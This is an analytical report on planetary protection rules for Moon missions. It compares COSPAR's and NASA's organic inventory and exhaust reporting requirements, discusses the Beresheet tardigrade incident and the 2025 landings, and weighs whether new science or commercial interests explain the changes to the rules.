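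The 2026 policy asks polar missions to count material from secondary payloads and to consider credible failures as well as the planned mission. Both additions address real problems. In 2019, Israel's space agency told COSPAR that another organisation had added tardigrades to Beresheet without telling the agency. A crash can also leave unburned propellant and broken hardware that would not have reached the surface in that form after a normal landing.

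#### Clarity of the guidelines

COSPAR intended no technical changes in 2024, but it introduced one confusing entry in a summary chart. The chart marked the organic inventory as "IIb only", although COSPAR still asked IIa missions in the text to list propulsion products. In 2026 COSPAR changed the chart to include both categories.

COSPAR also changed the policy's main objective in 2024, from protecting investigations of possible extraterrestrial "life forms, precursors, and remnants" to protecting the study of chemical evolution and the origin of life. The new wording makes it clearer why the Moon has rules at all, since nobody expects to find life there.

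### The European Science Foundation's review

ESA commissioned a further review of the shadowed regions from the European Science Foundation, a non-profit organisation that runs expert studies. The review was to examine how future exploration might contaminate these regions with organic or biological material, and whether the existing rules were adequate. The commissioning office at ESA also wanted practical advice on what scientists should do with organic inventories, and whether operators could do something more useful than supply a list. Sinibaldi and L’Haridon described the plan in *ESA & ESF planetary protection study*.

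The foundation chose eight European experts in fields including lunar geology, exploration technology, nuclear propulsion and polar microbiology. They were to hold one workshop to define the issues and gaps in knowledge, and another to agree on conclusions. The group would report to ESA's planetary protection approval authority, and ESA would use the advice in discussions led by COSPAR's panel. The experts reviewed existing knowledge rather than running a new experiment to measure how much contamination the ice could tolerate.

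*Scientific context for reviewing planetary protection protocols for lunar exploration* (Anand, Batty and colleagues, 2025), an early account of the work, distinguished contamination of the lunar atmosphere, the surface and the ground below it. Nobody knew how far contaminants would spread in the atmosphere or on the surface, or how long they would remain there, and it was unclear how deep drilling or trenching might carry them. Biological contamination was difficult to evaluate on the existing evidence.

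Inventories let scientists estimate how much organic material a mission carries, but Anand and colleagues pointed out that scientists cannot yet tell from these estimates whether the material would spoil research on prebiotic chemistry. They recommended laboratory experiments and simulations to learn where contaminants go and how long they last, followed by checks against real data. They also wanted scientists and companies to agree on ways to reduce contamination while respecting companies' need to keep some information private. They suggested the international agreements that protect Antarctica as a possible model for the shadowed regions.

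The finished study goes further by recommending environmental impact assessments, monitoring, and better ways to trace contaminants to their source, according to the European Science Foundation's *New ESF Study for ESA Identifies Measures to Protect the Moon’s Most Pristine Environments*. The experts wanted more measurements on the Moon to establish a baseline before activity increases. They also proposed that countries decide which shadowed regions to explore first and temporarily restrict access to some of them, to avoid a "gold rush" that could damage their scientific value.

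An impact assessment would require an operator to estimate its mission's effects in advance, whereas Category IIb requires the operator to report only what the spacecraft carries and releases. Temporary restrictions would be a much larger change, because COSPAR's lunar guidelines do not close any part of the Moon.

The case for temporary restrictions is that scientists can still study a crater after it is contaminated, but cannot recover its original surface. Restricting a few craters until someone has taken clean samples would leave many others open. The case against is partly scientific, since the experts could not say how much contamination would do harm, and partly political. In 2020, one American specialist objected to pre-emptive protected areas because so many countries and companies with different aims would be involved. COSPAR has no power to enforce a closure, so even a modest one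 would need the cooperation of every country able to reach the site.

The study's origin also matters when weighing its advice. Silvio Sinibaldi, ESA's planetary protection officer, helped present the plan and co-wrote the early account. Paiva, who had worked with him on the methane simulation, also co-wrote it. Their expertise was relevant, but an office responsible for planetary protection may be inclined to see a need for more of it, and companies may lean the other way.

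### Whether COSPAR restrained NASA or followed it

COSPAR seems to have adopted NASA's boundaries for its lunar zones, but it decided for itself how much missions had to report in each zone. NASA's two-zone scheme took effect in July 2020, while COSPAR's leaders were still considering one set of reporting rules for the whole Moon that September. COSPAR's final version used exactly the same latitudes as NASA's, so NASA probably influenced the result, although the National Academies had also drawn attention to the difference between polar and other landings.

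The influence did not always weaken the rules. The panel's leaders had been considering limiting the inventory to volatile gases, apparently across the whole Moon. That would have exempted polar landers from listing their solid organic materials. Instead, COSPAR divided the Moon into zones, which reduced the paperwork for most landings and kept the full inventory where it was most useful.

When NASA adopted IIa and IIb, less than four months after the Bureau approved them, it gave up Category I for most of the Moon and an inventory of only biological material at the poles. These concessions show COSPAR's restraint most clearly, and COSPAR could not have forced NASA to make them. NASA may have wanted common rules with its international partners, whose importance Seasly and Benardini later stressed. The National Academies had also advised it to keep following COSPAR's existing guidance for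 the time being.

Green represented NASA on the panel both before and after the May 2021 decision, so the agency had a part in the consensus rather than being overruled by an outside body. COSPAR's president, Len Fisk, had welcomed NASA's initiative and described COSPAR's own work in July 2021 as "relaxing requirements" while staying consistent with the latest science. The two organisations agreed that most lunar missions should report less, but disagreed about whether those missions should report anything.

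NASA also had a seat on the panel, this time held by Elaine Seasly, when the panel endorsed the broader 2026 wording. Eleven months later, Jared Isaacman ordered his review of NASA's requirements. If that review leads NASA to drop its lunar inventories, COSPAR can keep its own guidelines and try to persuade the agency to return to them, as it did in 2021, but it cannot make NASA's contractors follow them.

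## What a Moon mission must report today, and who checks

Isaacman's review could change what lunar missions report, but for now the procedure comes from the requirements NASA adopted in 2021 and a technical standard it added in August 2022. An operator determines the mission's category, lists materials if the category requires it, estimates what the lander will release, corrects the estimate at the end of the mission and sends the reports to NASA's archive. NASA's planetary protection officer reviews the documents for the agency's own missions. A company that flies without NASA gives some information to a launch licensing office, and no US agency has clear authority to ask it for anything after launch.

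### From the landing site to the archive

A NASA project manager has to consult the planetary protection officer about the mission's category while the mission is still a concept. NASA asks for the landing site, an overview of the hardware, any secondary payload with its own propulsion, and a plan for the end of the mission. The agency's mission directorate assigns the final category, and the officer has to agree. If the project later changes its trajectory or design, it must repeat this step.

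For the Moon the category depends almost entirely on latitude: IIb in the polar zones and IIa elsewhere. Orbiters need no inventory.

Only IIb missions must list their solid organic materials, and the 1 kg threshold still applies. NASA counts all carbon compounds as organic except carbides, carbonates, cyanides, carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide, so an epoxy resin counts but the carbon dioxide in engine exhaust does not. Engineers seldom need to compile the list from scratch, because spacecraft projects already keep a materials identification and usage list, which records what the parts are made of.

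In May 2025 NASA published two forms to standardise this work, one for the inventory and one for the reports after launch and at the end of the mission. Missions use the inventory form to list each material's name, its use and some information about the amount. The other form is mostly yes-or-no questions with space for explanations. NASA changed both forms after hearing from commercial providers, according to its *New Lunar Reporting Forms Now Available to Fulfill Reporting Requirements* (2025). The forms also provide a common format for missions that carry payloads from several other organisations.

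In their March 2026 briefing, Benardini and colleagues said that the reports need not be exhaustive or precise, and that an operator who does not know the actual masses can use estimated size bins. For example, under an older template, which the National Academies reprinted in 2020 as the *NASA Organic Inventory Template*, operators were to report a figure in kilograms for amounts above 1 kg, "small amounts" for 0.1 to 1 kg, and "traces" for anything less. NASA sets no limit on the type or quantity of organic material in any bin.

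Reporting rough masses is defensible. The outgassing rates that Boccelli and colleagues used for a lunar habitat differed by a factor of ten thousand, so a tenfold uncertainty in the mass of an adhesive would not be the largest error in such a calculation. A material's composition and how fast it gives off gas matter more than its exact mass, but a form that records name, use and amount captures neither directly.

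Before launch, operators of both IIa and IIb missions must assess the volatile organic materials, leftover propellant and combustion products that the spacecraft's propulsion, attitude control (the small thrusters that turn it) and other systems may release. NASA's standard sets no minimum mass for these releases. At the end of the mission, the operator reports what remains on board and what has escaped. Benardini and colleagues call this the "actual" figure, but expect it to come from an updated model and the disposal plan. The procedure does not require anyone to measure what a lander released on the Moon.

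NASA then archives the reports and notes which parts it cannot release freely because they contain trade secrets or fall under export controls. COSPAR, by contrast, recommends that operators share their planetary protection plans with it before launch, and it puts mission reports in an open repository. Benardini and colleagues suggest that COSPAR's panel could coordinate reports between countries "as needed", so it is uncertain how much a foreign scientist will be able to read.

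The archive also holds no samples of lunar lander materials for comparison. For missions to Mars and other sensitive worlds, NASA keeps 50 g of each organic material present in amounts above 25 kg. The 2022 standard limits this requirement to Categories III and IV. Hoey and colleagues wrote that it also applies to the Moon, but they cited NASA's older requirements, and every mission they list in the archive went to Mars. A chemist who finds an unfamiliar compound in lunar ice may therefore know a sealant's trade name from a form but have no sample of it to run through the same instrument.

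The planetary protection officer alone can approve a lunar mission's reports, whereas Mars landers need the agreement of NASA's chief of safety. The officer may inspect hardware and take independent samples. That power is useful for Mars missions, which require spore counts, but lunar missions have no bioburden rule, so the officer mainly checks documents.

The materials lists that projects submit are often incomplete. Hoey and colleagues found many entries that lacked a quantity, a location on the spacecraft or information on how the material was processed. They were describing NASA's inventories in general, but lunar missions draw on the same kind of list. They also wrote that the existing framework leaves out exhaust, venting and leaks. But the 2022 standard calls for reports of volatile releases from lunar landers, so NASA's practice seems to have lagged behind its written rule.

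### Where NASA asks for less than COSPAR

NASA requires a few missions to report less than COSPAR's 2026 guidelines do. The clearest case is a landing in a permanently shadowed region outside the polar zones. COSPAR puts every such region in Category IIb, but NASA's standard includes only ground inside the polar zones. A lander in a permanently shadowed crater at 75°S would have to list all its organic materials above 1 kg under COSPAR's guidelines, but only its volatile releases under NASA's standard.

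Another gap is that NASA's 2021 requirements cover only robotic missions, although COSPAR puts crewed missions in the same lunar categories. In March 2026, NASA's planetary protection office planned to extend its requirements to crewed missions and hoped to have a draft ready for internal review in four to six months. In practice, it had already started by January, when *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) listed a pre-launch report for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, and work on the category and reports for Artemis III.

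NASA's March briefing also summarises the agency's rule too narrowly. A table in the briefing lists "volatiles released by propulsion system" as what IIa landers report, but the standard also covers attitude control and other spacecraft systems, which would include a cabin vent. An operator who relied on the briefing alone could leave out the life-support gases that make crewed landers harder to track than robotic ones.

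COSPAR's example of a good inventory also includes each material's chemical composition, outgassing properties and supplier. This is guidance for a mission's internal files, and COSPAR does not expect operators to submit all of it. The European Space Agency published its own templates in July 2026. *ESA Planetary Protection Requirements Compliance Verification Handbook* (Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich, 2026) provides one for bulk materials and another for propulsion and life support, and an annex describes a model of how organic molecules travel across the Moon. An inventory is more useful if it feeds directly into such a model.

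In other respects NASA was ahead of COSPAR. The broader wording for ordinary landers that COSPAR adopted in 2026, and its advice to count secondary payloads and plausible failures at the poles, are almost identical to the text of NASA's 2022 standard. That standard is the most likely source of the change to IIa. American landers therefore had the wider duty for more than three years before COSPAR recommended it to everyone else.

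### Two landings in March 2025

Two American companies landed spacecraft on the Moon within four days of each other in March 2025, one in each category. Firefly Aerospace put Blue Ghost in Mare Crisium, a plain of old lava on the near side. NASA's *CLPS* (2025), the mission's press kit, shows Mare Crisium on its landing map. Intuitive Machines sent IM-2 to the Mons Mouton region near the south pole. Both carried NASA instruments under the agency's commercial delivery programme, so NASA could apply its reporting rules through the contracts.

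The masses in the table are estimates. Hoey and colleagues compiled the Blue Ghost figures from public data, and the IM-2 figures are more heavily rounded. The last two rows follow from NASA's 2022 standard, not from the companies' reports.

| | Blue Ghost | IM-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | 2 March 2025, Mare Crisium | 6 March 2025, Mons Mouton region |
| Latitude | About 19°N | About 85°S |
| Category | IIa | IIb |
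| Propellant | Monomethylhydrazine and MON-3, a form of nitrogen tetroxide | Liquid methane and liquid oxygen |
| Mass at launch (estimate) | 1,500 kg | Roughly 2,000 kg |
| Propellant at launch (estimate) | 1,000 kg | Probably more than 1,000 kg |
| Volatile releases and leftover propellant | Required | Required |
| All organic materials above 1 kg | Not required | Required |

Each mission's category was clear, because Blue Ghost landed about 2,000 km from the northern polar zone and IM-2 was more than 150 km inside the southern one. Both missions launched before NASA issued the new forms, so their pre-launch reports could not have used them, but the 2022 standard already specified what the reports had to contain.

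Blue Ghost's operator had to account for propellant and exhaust. The lander carried about 1,000 kg of propellant, and the National Academies had calculated the exhaust composition of an engine that burns nearly the same pair of chemicals. Applying those proportions to Blue Ghost's propellant gives a first estimate of about 420 kg of nitrogen, 300 kg of carbon dioxide, 210 kg of water and 0.6 kg of methane. These are upper limits for what reached the Moon, because the lander burned part of the propellant on the way.

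Firefly then had to correct the figures in its end-of-mission report and record what was left. Monomethylhydrazine is a volatile organic compound, so the report had to include any remaining in the tanks. The company received its last data from the lander on 16 March, after more than 14 days of work on the surface and about five hours of lunar night (Firefly Aerospace, 2025). It did not have to list Blue Ghost's paints, cable insulation or adhesives, however much they weighed.

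IM-2 needed both kinds of record. Its full inventory had to cover materials such as composites, insulation and adhesives that each totalled more than 1 kg. Under NASA's standard, a complete inventory should also include secondary payloads, which on IM-2 included rovers and a small hopper built to jump into a shadowed crater. Much of this hardware came from other organisations, so Intuitive Machines needed their figures as well as its own.

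IM-2 also shows why the end-of-mission correction matters. It came to rest on its side in a crater, and the company ended the mission the next day. By the estimate above, one kilogram of leftover methane leaking from its tanks would exceed all the methane in Blue Ghost's exhaust. A lander that fails early is less likely to send back good readings of how much propellant remains, so the final report may be least accurate when the leftover propellant matters most.

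### How launch licensing reaches private missions

NASA's rules don't cover a company that pays for its own lander and uses no NASA resources. The US government oversees such a company's mission mainly at launch. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and reviews payloads that no other agency licenses. It can refuse a launch that would endanger public safety, property, national security or American foreign policy interests.

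NASA advises the FAA on planetary protection during these reviews. NASA (2022) described this as its main way of advising on missions outside its own programmes. In 2021 it also supported work on a national strategy for supervising such missions, as the Outer Space Treaty requires, but the government had paused the effort by 2022.

The FAA can stop a launch, but a House of Representatives committee wrote in 1997 that the agency may not regulate what a payload does between the end of the launch and any return to Earth. The FAA therefore has no obvious means of demanding an end-of-mission report. When Beresheet launched in 2019, the agency's rules required the payload's name, size, weight, owner, orbit, hazardous materials and planned operations, but not an organic inventory.

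*No Tardigrades Here*, a post on the space law blog Ground Based Space Matters, questions whether the FAA should assess planetary protection at all. It argues that Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty addresses governments, and that Congress would have to turn it into domestic law before an agency could apply it to a company. Even if that is right, Article VI still requires the United States to supervise private missions, and the national strategy was supposed to decide how.

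Private operators can still report voluntarily. Benardini said in 2025 that the new forms might suit commercial missions that go through NASA's voluntary payload review. An operator that hopes to sell services to NASA later has much more reason to cooperate than one with no such plans.

### The tardigrades aboard Beresheet

Beresheet, a lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL and Israel Aerospace Industries, launched on a SpaceX rocket in February 2019. It was meant to be the first private spacecraft to land softly on the Moon, but it crashed there in April with animals on board, which the public learned about that summer.

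The Arch Mission Foundation, which tries to preserve human knowledge by sending copies into space, had placed tardigrades in a payload called the Lunar Library. Tardigrades are less than a millimetre long and can survive drying out by going dormant. Physics World's *Anything to declare* describes an archive of 30 million pages, DNA from human hair and blood, and tardigrades sealed in resin between layers of metal. SpaceIL did not know about the tardigrades, according to The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 1)*.

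The FAA evidently did not know about the cargo either. Ground Based Space Matters obtained the FAA's payload review through a freedom of information request and found no mention of it. The review recorded that SpaceIL had described its mission as Category II, and that the FAA planned to check "the execution of contamination control measures" before launch. The FAA had looked further into planetary protection than its own list of questions required, but it still missed the cargo because the only organisation that knew about it had not told anyone.

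The biological risk was negligible. Dormant tardigrades need liquid water to revive, and Astronomy's *What happened to those tardigrades sent to the Moon?* (2024) concluded that the Moon is too harsh even for them. The 2019 review board thought the government would probably have readily granted a payload licence if someone had declared the tardigrades, because Category II did not forbid them. In its report, which NASA published, the board treated the failure to declare the cargo as the problem.

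Launch companies cannot check every payload, and a customer with something to hide can falsify the paperwork. The board therefore advised the government to punish the "root perpetrator" of a breach rather than add checks for everyone else. This is sensible with respect to launch companies. SpaceX could hardly have found dried animals inside sealed resin without taking apart another organisation's payload, and requiring such inspections would have burdened hundreds of honest customers.

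Punishment only deters people who expect to be caught, however. If an offender has a 1% chance of discovery, a fine of $1 million is an expected cost of $10,000. Punishment also requires an agency with power over the offender. In this case the FAA's licensee was SpaceX, the lander belonged to an Israeli organisation, and the foundation supplied only a small payload. The board did not say in its recommendation who would impose the penalty or under what law. A simpler addition would be to require a signed declaration from every payload supplier, passed on to the lander's operator and the FAA. This would not stop a determined liar, but suppliers would have to answer the question directly, and a false answer would be easier to punish.

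The board also did not mention that an organic inventory with a 1 kg threshold was a poor tool for finding tardigrades, since thousands of them weigh far less than a gram. The older NASA template would have revealed them if the supplier had been honest, because it included biological payloads and had a line for traces. The 2022 standard requires a biological inventory only for Category III and IV missions. If a NASA lander carried the same library today, the tardigrades might not appear anywhere in its planetary protection reports, even if everyone involved told the truth.

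NASA can defend that result, since it no longer regards biological contamination of the Moon as a concern. But the National Academies had wanted operators to report organisms they carried on purpose, and one line on the inventory form would be enough for that. Beresheet also matters for chemical contamination, because if one supplier can add animals without telling the lander's operator, another can fail to report a kilogram of adhesive, and the press is unlikely to cover that.

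### Whether the reports are worth keeping

In March 2026, Benardini and colleagues from NASA's planetary protection office, which runs the reporting system, told the National Academies that the pace and complexity of lunar exploration were starting "to call into question the value and intent of reporting". One mission can now combine an orbiter, a lander, spacewalks, cargo and a crew. The hardware can come from NASA, its partners and private customers, and someone has to gather the materials data from all of them.

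The same briefing weakens part of this complaint. It presents reporting as something missions already do, and quotes the phrase "we already have that data". Materials lists, cargo manifests, packing lists and contamination analyses all exist for engineering reasons. If so, the extra work is extracting and combining information the project needs anyway. That work increases with the number of organisations involved, but NASA has not published an estimate of it.

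Benardini and colleagues suggested a possible way to reduce the work. They asked whether, in NASA's programme for crewed missions to the Moon and Mars, the first mission could report its organic materials in full and later missions with the same design could report only the differences.

The idea suits spacecraft that come off a production line. If I₁ is the first lander's inventory and Δ₂, Δ₃ and so on are the changes from one lander to the next, the inventory of the nth lander is

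Iₙ = I₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + … + Δₙ

No information is lost if the first inventory and every later report of changes are complete. But a blank in the first inventory carries over into all the later ones, and so does the omission when a project forgets to report a change. The blank entries that Hoey and colleagues found make this a serious weakness. NASA could reduce the risk by checking the first inventory much more carefully than it checks lists now, and by asking for a new full inventory every few missions.

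Two landers of the same design may still burn different amounts of propellant, vent different amounts of gas and land in different places. The second also adds its exhaust to whatever the first one left, so a report of "no change" must not be taken to mean that nothing was released. Each mission would still need to report its own figures for propellant burned near the Moon, propellant left over, major vents and landing position, but these are only a handful of numbers.

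A stronger argument for cutting back is that scientists may never use the lists. Benardini and colleagues gave no example of anyone who had used a lunar inventory to interpret a measurement, and Anand and colleagues found that scientists cannot yet use an inventory to determine whether the contamination would spoil their research. A long list with missing quantities could even give scientists false confidence, because if a compound is not on it, they may wrongly conclude that the lander did not bring it.

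That is mainly an argument for better lists. Hoey and colleagues want NASA to insist that projects fill in the required entries and record how much of each material's surface is exposed to vacuum. They also suggest using results from a common prelaunch test in which engineers heat and cool the spacecraft in a vacuum chamber. The gas that condenses during the test shows which compounds the finished spacecraft gives off, which a list of trade names cannot show. Keeping the results would cost little compared with running the test. Hoey and colleagues have proposed a working group with the European and Japanese space agencies to share such data.

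The argument for full records is that they must be made before anyone knows how they will be used. NASA was already considering such records before the first crewed landing. *Planning study for an organic constituents inventory program* (Lyle, 1968) evaluated ways to keep an inventory of the organic material that spacecraft delivered to the Moon. Nobody then could have known which instruments would later examine the samples or the poles. Benardini and colleagues write that NASA still cannot predict everything future scientists will need, and they call today's reports a starting point.

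Small lunar companies may also close, merge or discard their files long before anyone drills into the polar ice, so NASA may be unable to obtain records it did not request earlier. It can discard any records it collects that turn out to be useless.

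## Whether new evidence or new interests explain the change

Lunar reports are easy to prepare before launch and hard to reconstruct decades later, so NASA's decision in 2020 to stop asking most missions for them needs an explanation. One possibility is that new evidence showed regulators the reports were unnecessary. The other is that the interests of people who had to comply, or who wanted to land soon, explain the change better than any scientific finding does. These explanations lead to different predictions.

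| | Correction by evidence | Erosion by interests |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The change follows a finding or a scientific review | The change follows a deadline, a contract or a request from those regulated |
| Direction | Rules loosen where the risk looks smaller and tighten where it looks larger | Rules mostly loosen |
| Place | The lightest duties apply where contamination matters least | The lightest duties apply where missions want to land |
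| Authorship | Bodies with the same findings write similar rules | Bodies with missions to fly write looser rules than other bodies |

Both can be partly true, and different parts of the change may have different causes.

### What was at stake on the Moon

NASA had been planning to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028. On 26 March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence told the agency to land them near the south pole within five years. Four weeks later NASA announced the review board.

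NASA was also becoming a customer for lunar landings. In November 2018 it chose nine companies, including Lockheed Martin, to compete to deliver its instruments to the Moon, under contracts worth up to $2.6 billion over ten years. It added SpaceX and Blue Origin a year later. In April 2020, ten weeks before the lunar directive, it paid SpaceX, Dynetics and a team led by Blue Origin, which included Lockheed Martin, to design landers for astronauts. By the time NASA changed its rules, the three companies with employees on the review board, SpaceX, Blue Origin and Lockheed Martin, therefore all stood to sell it lunar landings.

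The National Academies noted in 2020 that as many as seven space agencies planned more than a dozen Moon missions over the next five years, many of them to the poles. Much of this activity targeted the ice there, which also attracted companies that hoped to turn the water into fuel.

The stakes have grown since. President Trump's executive order of 18 December 2025, *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for Americans to return to the Moon by 2028 and for the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030. One stated purpose of the landings is to "lay the foundations for lunar economic development". The order also seeks at least $50 billion of additional investment in American space markets by 2028, though that target covers the whole industry, not only the Moon.

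To pursue these goals, NASA planned in March to spend about $20 billion over seven years on a base at the south pole and $6 billion over a decade on commercial deliveries, according to The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026). Up to 30 robotic landers would fly there, starting in 2027. Later in the year NASA merged its human spaceflight divisions, and Eos, a science news magazine, quoted NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, on the agency's "extreme focus" on carrying out the order.

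The 2025 order cannot explain changes that NASA and COSPAR made in 2020 and 2021. It could have influenced Isaacman's directive of September 2026, but it does not mention planetary protection. One clause might matter for COSPAR because it gave NASA 120 days to make its international arrangements support the order's priorities, and allowed the agency to modify or terminate arrangements where the law permitted. But the clause does not name COSPAR, and following its voluntary policy may not count as an arrangement.

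### Evidence of motive and evidence of influence

These deadlines and contracts show that companies and the government had reasons to want fast, cheap landings, but not that anyone changed a rule for those reasons.

A company's incentive to oppose a reporting rule depends on what the reports cost, so the value of its contract makes that incentive look larger than it was. Suppose the reports for a small lander occupied one engineer for six months, at a total cost of $150,000. The first landing contracts that NASA awarded, in May 2019, were worth between $77 million and $97 million, so the reports would have cost less than 0.2% of any of them. Neither NASA nor the review board published a figure, so the true cost may be higher or lower, but the reporting rule was unlikely to determine whether a company flew.

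Companies might still have cared about what the reports could lead to. A regulator that lists what landers leave at the poles could later limit it or close some craters. Most of the specialists who answered COSPAR's consultation in 2020 thought protected areas would ease their concerns. Companies had a stronger reason to want the Mars rules changed, because the microbe limits there affect how engineers build and clean a spacecraft. The review board covered the Moon and Mars in one report, so a general push for lighter rules could have loosened the Moon's rules too.

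There is some direct evidence of industry influence. An industry-led committee asked for the review, and four of the board's eleven members came from industry. The board's report, which NASA published, said that private companies' plans to land cargo and people on the Moon and Mars "provide important considerations" for updating the policy. The report gave easier exploration as one reason for its lunar recommendation. Mike Gold chaired the committee that first complained about COSPAR's rules and was a senior NASA official when the agency presented the directive.

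Other evidence weakens the case that the companies drove the change. The advisory council's request did not single out the Moon. It also came in December 2018, more than three months before Pence set the 2024 deadline, so the deadline did not start the review. Scientists wanted changes too. When the board reported in October 2019, SpacePolicyOnline observed that scientists and the commercial sector agreed that the principles were outdated.

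NASA may not have needed much persuading. Thomas Zurbuchen, NASA's science chief, wrote in a cover letter to the board's report that the board "reaffirms the direction of NASA's thinking". He wanted a policy that would enable public and private exploration, comply with the treaty and protect future discoveries. This suggests that NASA's own interests mattered most. The agency wrote the rules and had to follow them. It also bought landings from companies bound by the same rules, and had a presidential deadline to meet. It could have relaxed the rules to suit its own programme without any company lobbying for a particular clause.

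### What scientists learned between 2008 and 2020

COSPAR tightened the lunar rules in 2008 because of possible ice at the poles. Later evidence would justify loosening them only if it showed that the ice mattered less than scientists had thought, or that spacecraft were less likely to contaminate it.

Research on the ice mostly gave scientists more reason to protect the polar record. The debris that LCROSS threw up from Cabeus crater in 2009 contained simple organic compounds, including about 3% as much ethylene as water, according to the National Academies. In 2018 researchers reported direct evidence of ice exposed at the surface. A 2019 study estimated that up to 100 billion tonnes might lie within a few metres of the surface, although nobody had confirmed such thick deposits.

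Discoveries at the Moon's poles increased both the poles' scientific value and their value as a source of fuel, which gave companies and governments more reason to go there. The timing of the rule change is therefore hard to interpret, because the new interests arose partly from the new evidence.

Some findings were reassuring. Nobody had reported chemical differences between Apollo soil scoured by a lander's exhaust and soil from undisturbed ground. But the Apollo crews landed in warm places at low and middle latitudes, where gases do not stay frozen, and the National Academies cautioned that soil in the shadowed craters might respond very differently. The 2019 model of microbes dying on lunar landers was stronger evidence, but it concerned biology, and COSPAR had put the Moon in Category II because of chemistry.

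The best scientific argument for relaxation came after NASA had acted. In late 2020 the National Academies calculated that exhaust would add very little to the ice in a typical sample, but said that more information was needed to decide whether this was harmful contamination. They also cited new research on tiny cold traps, which raised the estimated area where ice could collect from 17,000 to about 40,000 square kilometres. Exhaust would be spread more thinly over that larger area, but it could be found in more places.

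According to the National Academies, a guiding principle of planetary protection has been to start cautiously and relax the standards only when new scientific understanding and consensus support doing so. NASA's directive of July 2020 did not follow that principle. No spacecraft had landed in the shadowed regions since 2008 to examine them directly, and the agency had not finished the study its own board had recommended.

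According to the National Academies, exhaust was a common concern in the answers that NASA's Lunar Exploration Analysis Group, a forum for lunar scientists and engineers, sent to COSPAR in May 2020. Two months after this warning, NASA stopped asking any lunar mission to report its organic exhaust products. This is the strongest piece of evidence against the view that new science drove the directive.

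### Whether the 2008 rule was too broad

A regulator can also correct a rule that was badly designed from the start, without any new discovery. NASA traces the 2008 change to concern about polar deposits, but COSPAR required the same organic inventory from every lander, wherever it landed.

COSPAR's 2008 requirement that landers list their materials was too broad for solids, because most of the gas they release stays near the lander. If COSPAR had asked then which contaminants were likely to reach the ice, it could have exempted distant landers from listing solids.

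Covering the whole Moon was right for exhaust. The best evidence, Parvathy Prem's simulation, did not appear until 2020, but simple physics had already suggested that exhaust could travel far.

The excessive breadth of the 2008 rule therefore justifies part of the relaxation, namely COSPAR's 2021 decision to let landers away from the poles leave solid materials out of the organic inventory. It does not justify NASA's decision to exempt the same landers from reporting their exhaust, or to drop the organic inventory at the poles, where COSPAR had good reason to ask for it.

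Neither new evidence nor new interests explain the polar part of NASA's directive well. Evidence does not explain why NASA replaced the organic inventory there with a biological one, which the National Academies found "not scientifically justified". A wish to please industry does not explain it well either, because companies gained little: they still had to compile a list, and crewed missions also had to account for biological waste. If NASA had only wanted to please industry, it would have dropped these requirements too.

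A mistake about the rule's purpose explains the swap better. The review board's glossary defined forward contamination as biological, and NASA wrote "biological contamination" into its new lunar category. If officials thought the problem was microbes, a list of organisms would have seemed the natural way to protect the poles. Interests may still have played a part, because an agency under less time pressure might have asked lunar chemists to check the draft.

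### How NASA's rule differed from COSPAR's

COSPAR's 2021 revision offers a rough test of whether a rule's strictness depends on who writes it. NASA, which had a deadline and landing contracts, had required nothing from ordinary landers. COSPAR, whose panel had no company members, asked those landers to report their exhaust and kept the requirement for a full organic inventory for landings at the poles.

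The erosion hypothesis predicts this difference. But COSPAR's panel had more evidence when it decided in May 2021, including Prem's simulation and the National Academies' report, so authorship can't explain the whole gap. Still, concern about exhaust was on record before NASA issued its directive, and the agency could have waited for the National Academies, whose committee began its open meetings two months after the directive.

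How the rules vary by location is a harder test for the erosion hypothesis. If interests drove the change, the rules should be lightest at the south pole, where companies and governments mainly want to go. NASA's 2020 scheme removed the organic inventory at the poles but still required more there than elsewhere. Since 2021 the fullest inventory has applied where NASA wants to build a base. The permanent rules are strictest where the science is most valuable, even though the money is going there too.

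Later changes also do not fit a simple account of weakening rules, because they made the rules stricter for ordinary landers while plans for landings were growing. NASA's *NPR 8715.24* restored most of the lost duties in 2021, and NASA and COSPAR later widened the report on volatile releases.

### COSPAR's treatment of icy worlds and Mars

COSPAR's 2026 policy made the default rules stricter for some destinations where commercial interests are weaker. Few companies have plans for the moons of Jupiter and Saturn or for other icy bodies. The policy now places orbiters to all "icy worlds" in Category III by default and landers in Category IV. An icy world is a body massive enough to be nearly round, with an outer layer made mostly of water ice. Previously, these categories applied specifically to Europa and Enceladus, while missions to some other icy bodies began in Category II with extra conditions.

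COSPAR explained that new analysis of spacecraft data had raised concerns about more of these bodies, including Ganymede, Titan and Ceres. To get a lower category under the new rule, a mission team must show that there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that any part of the spacecraft will, within 1,000 years, reach an environment warm enough for Earth organisms to replicate. For a European mission to Ganymede, researchers had calculated that the journey down through the ice would take at least 7,000 years, long enough to justify Category II.

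The new policy is stricter in some ways but not in others. COSPAR stopped treating liquid water alone as the sign of danger, because some brines stay liquid at temperatures too cold for any Earth organism to grow. It also exempted missions already on their way or in advanced development, so space agencies did not have to redesign them.

The 2019 review board asked for lighter rules on icy worlds as well as on the Moon. It called the limit of fewer than one living microbe for Europa and Enceladus missions "unnecessarily conservative" and asked NASA to reassess it. The board thought that few microbes on a spacecraft could survive and multiply there, and that scientists could easily distinguish any native life from life brought from Earth. COSPAR relaxed most of its reporting requirements for lunar missions, but it kept strict defaults for Europa and Enceladus and extended them to other bodies.

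We would expect this contrast if commercial interests had eroded the rules, because companies had plans for the Moon and few for Europa. We would also expect it if COSPAR had corrected the rules in light of evidence, because Earth organisms might grow in an ocean under Europa's ice but not on the Moon. The comparison shows that COSPAR can tighten rules in response to new findings, but not what the panel would have done if companies had been preparing to mine Europa.

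Mars is a better test because both the scientific concern and the interests are serious. SpaceX has long planned to send people there, and the 2025 executive order describes the return to the Moon as preparation for Mars. The 2026 policy keeps an older statement that planetary protection goals "should not be relaxed to accommodate a human mission to Mars". If pressure from missions easily overrode COSPAR's scientific aims, COSPAR would probably have removed that statement.

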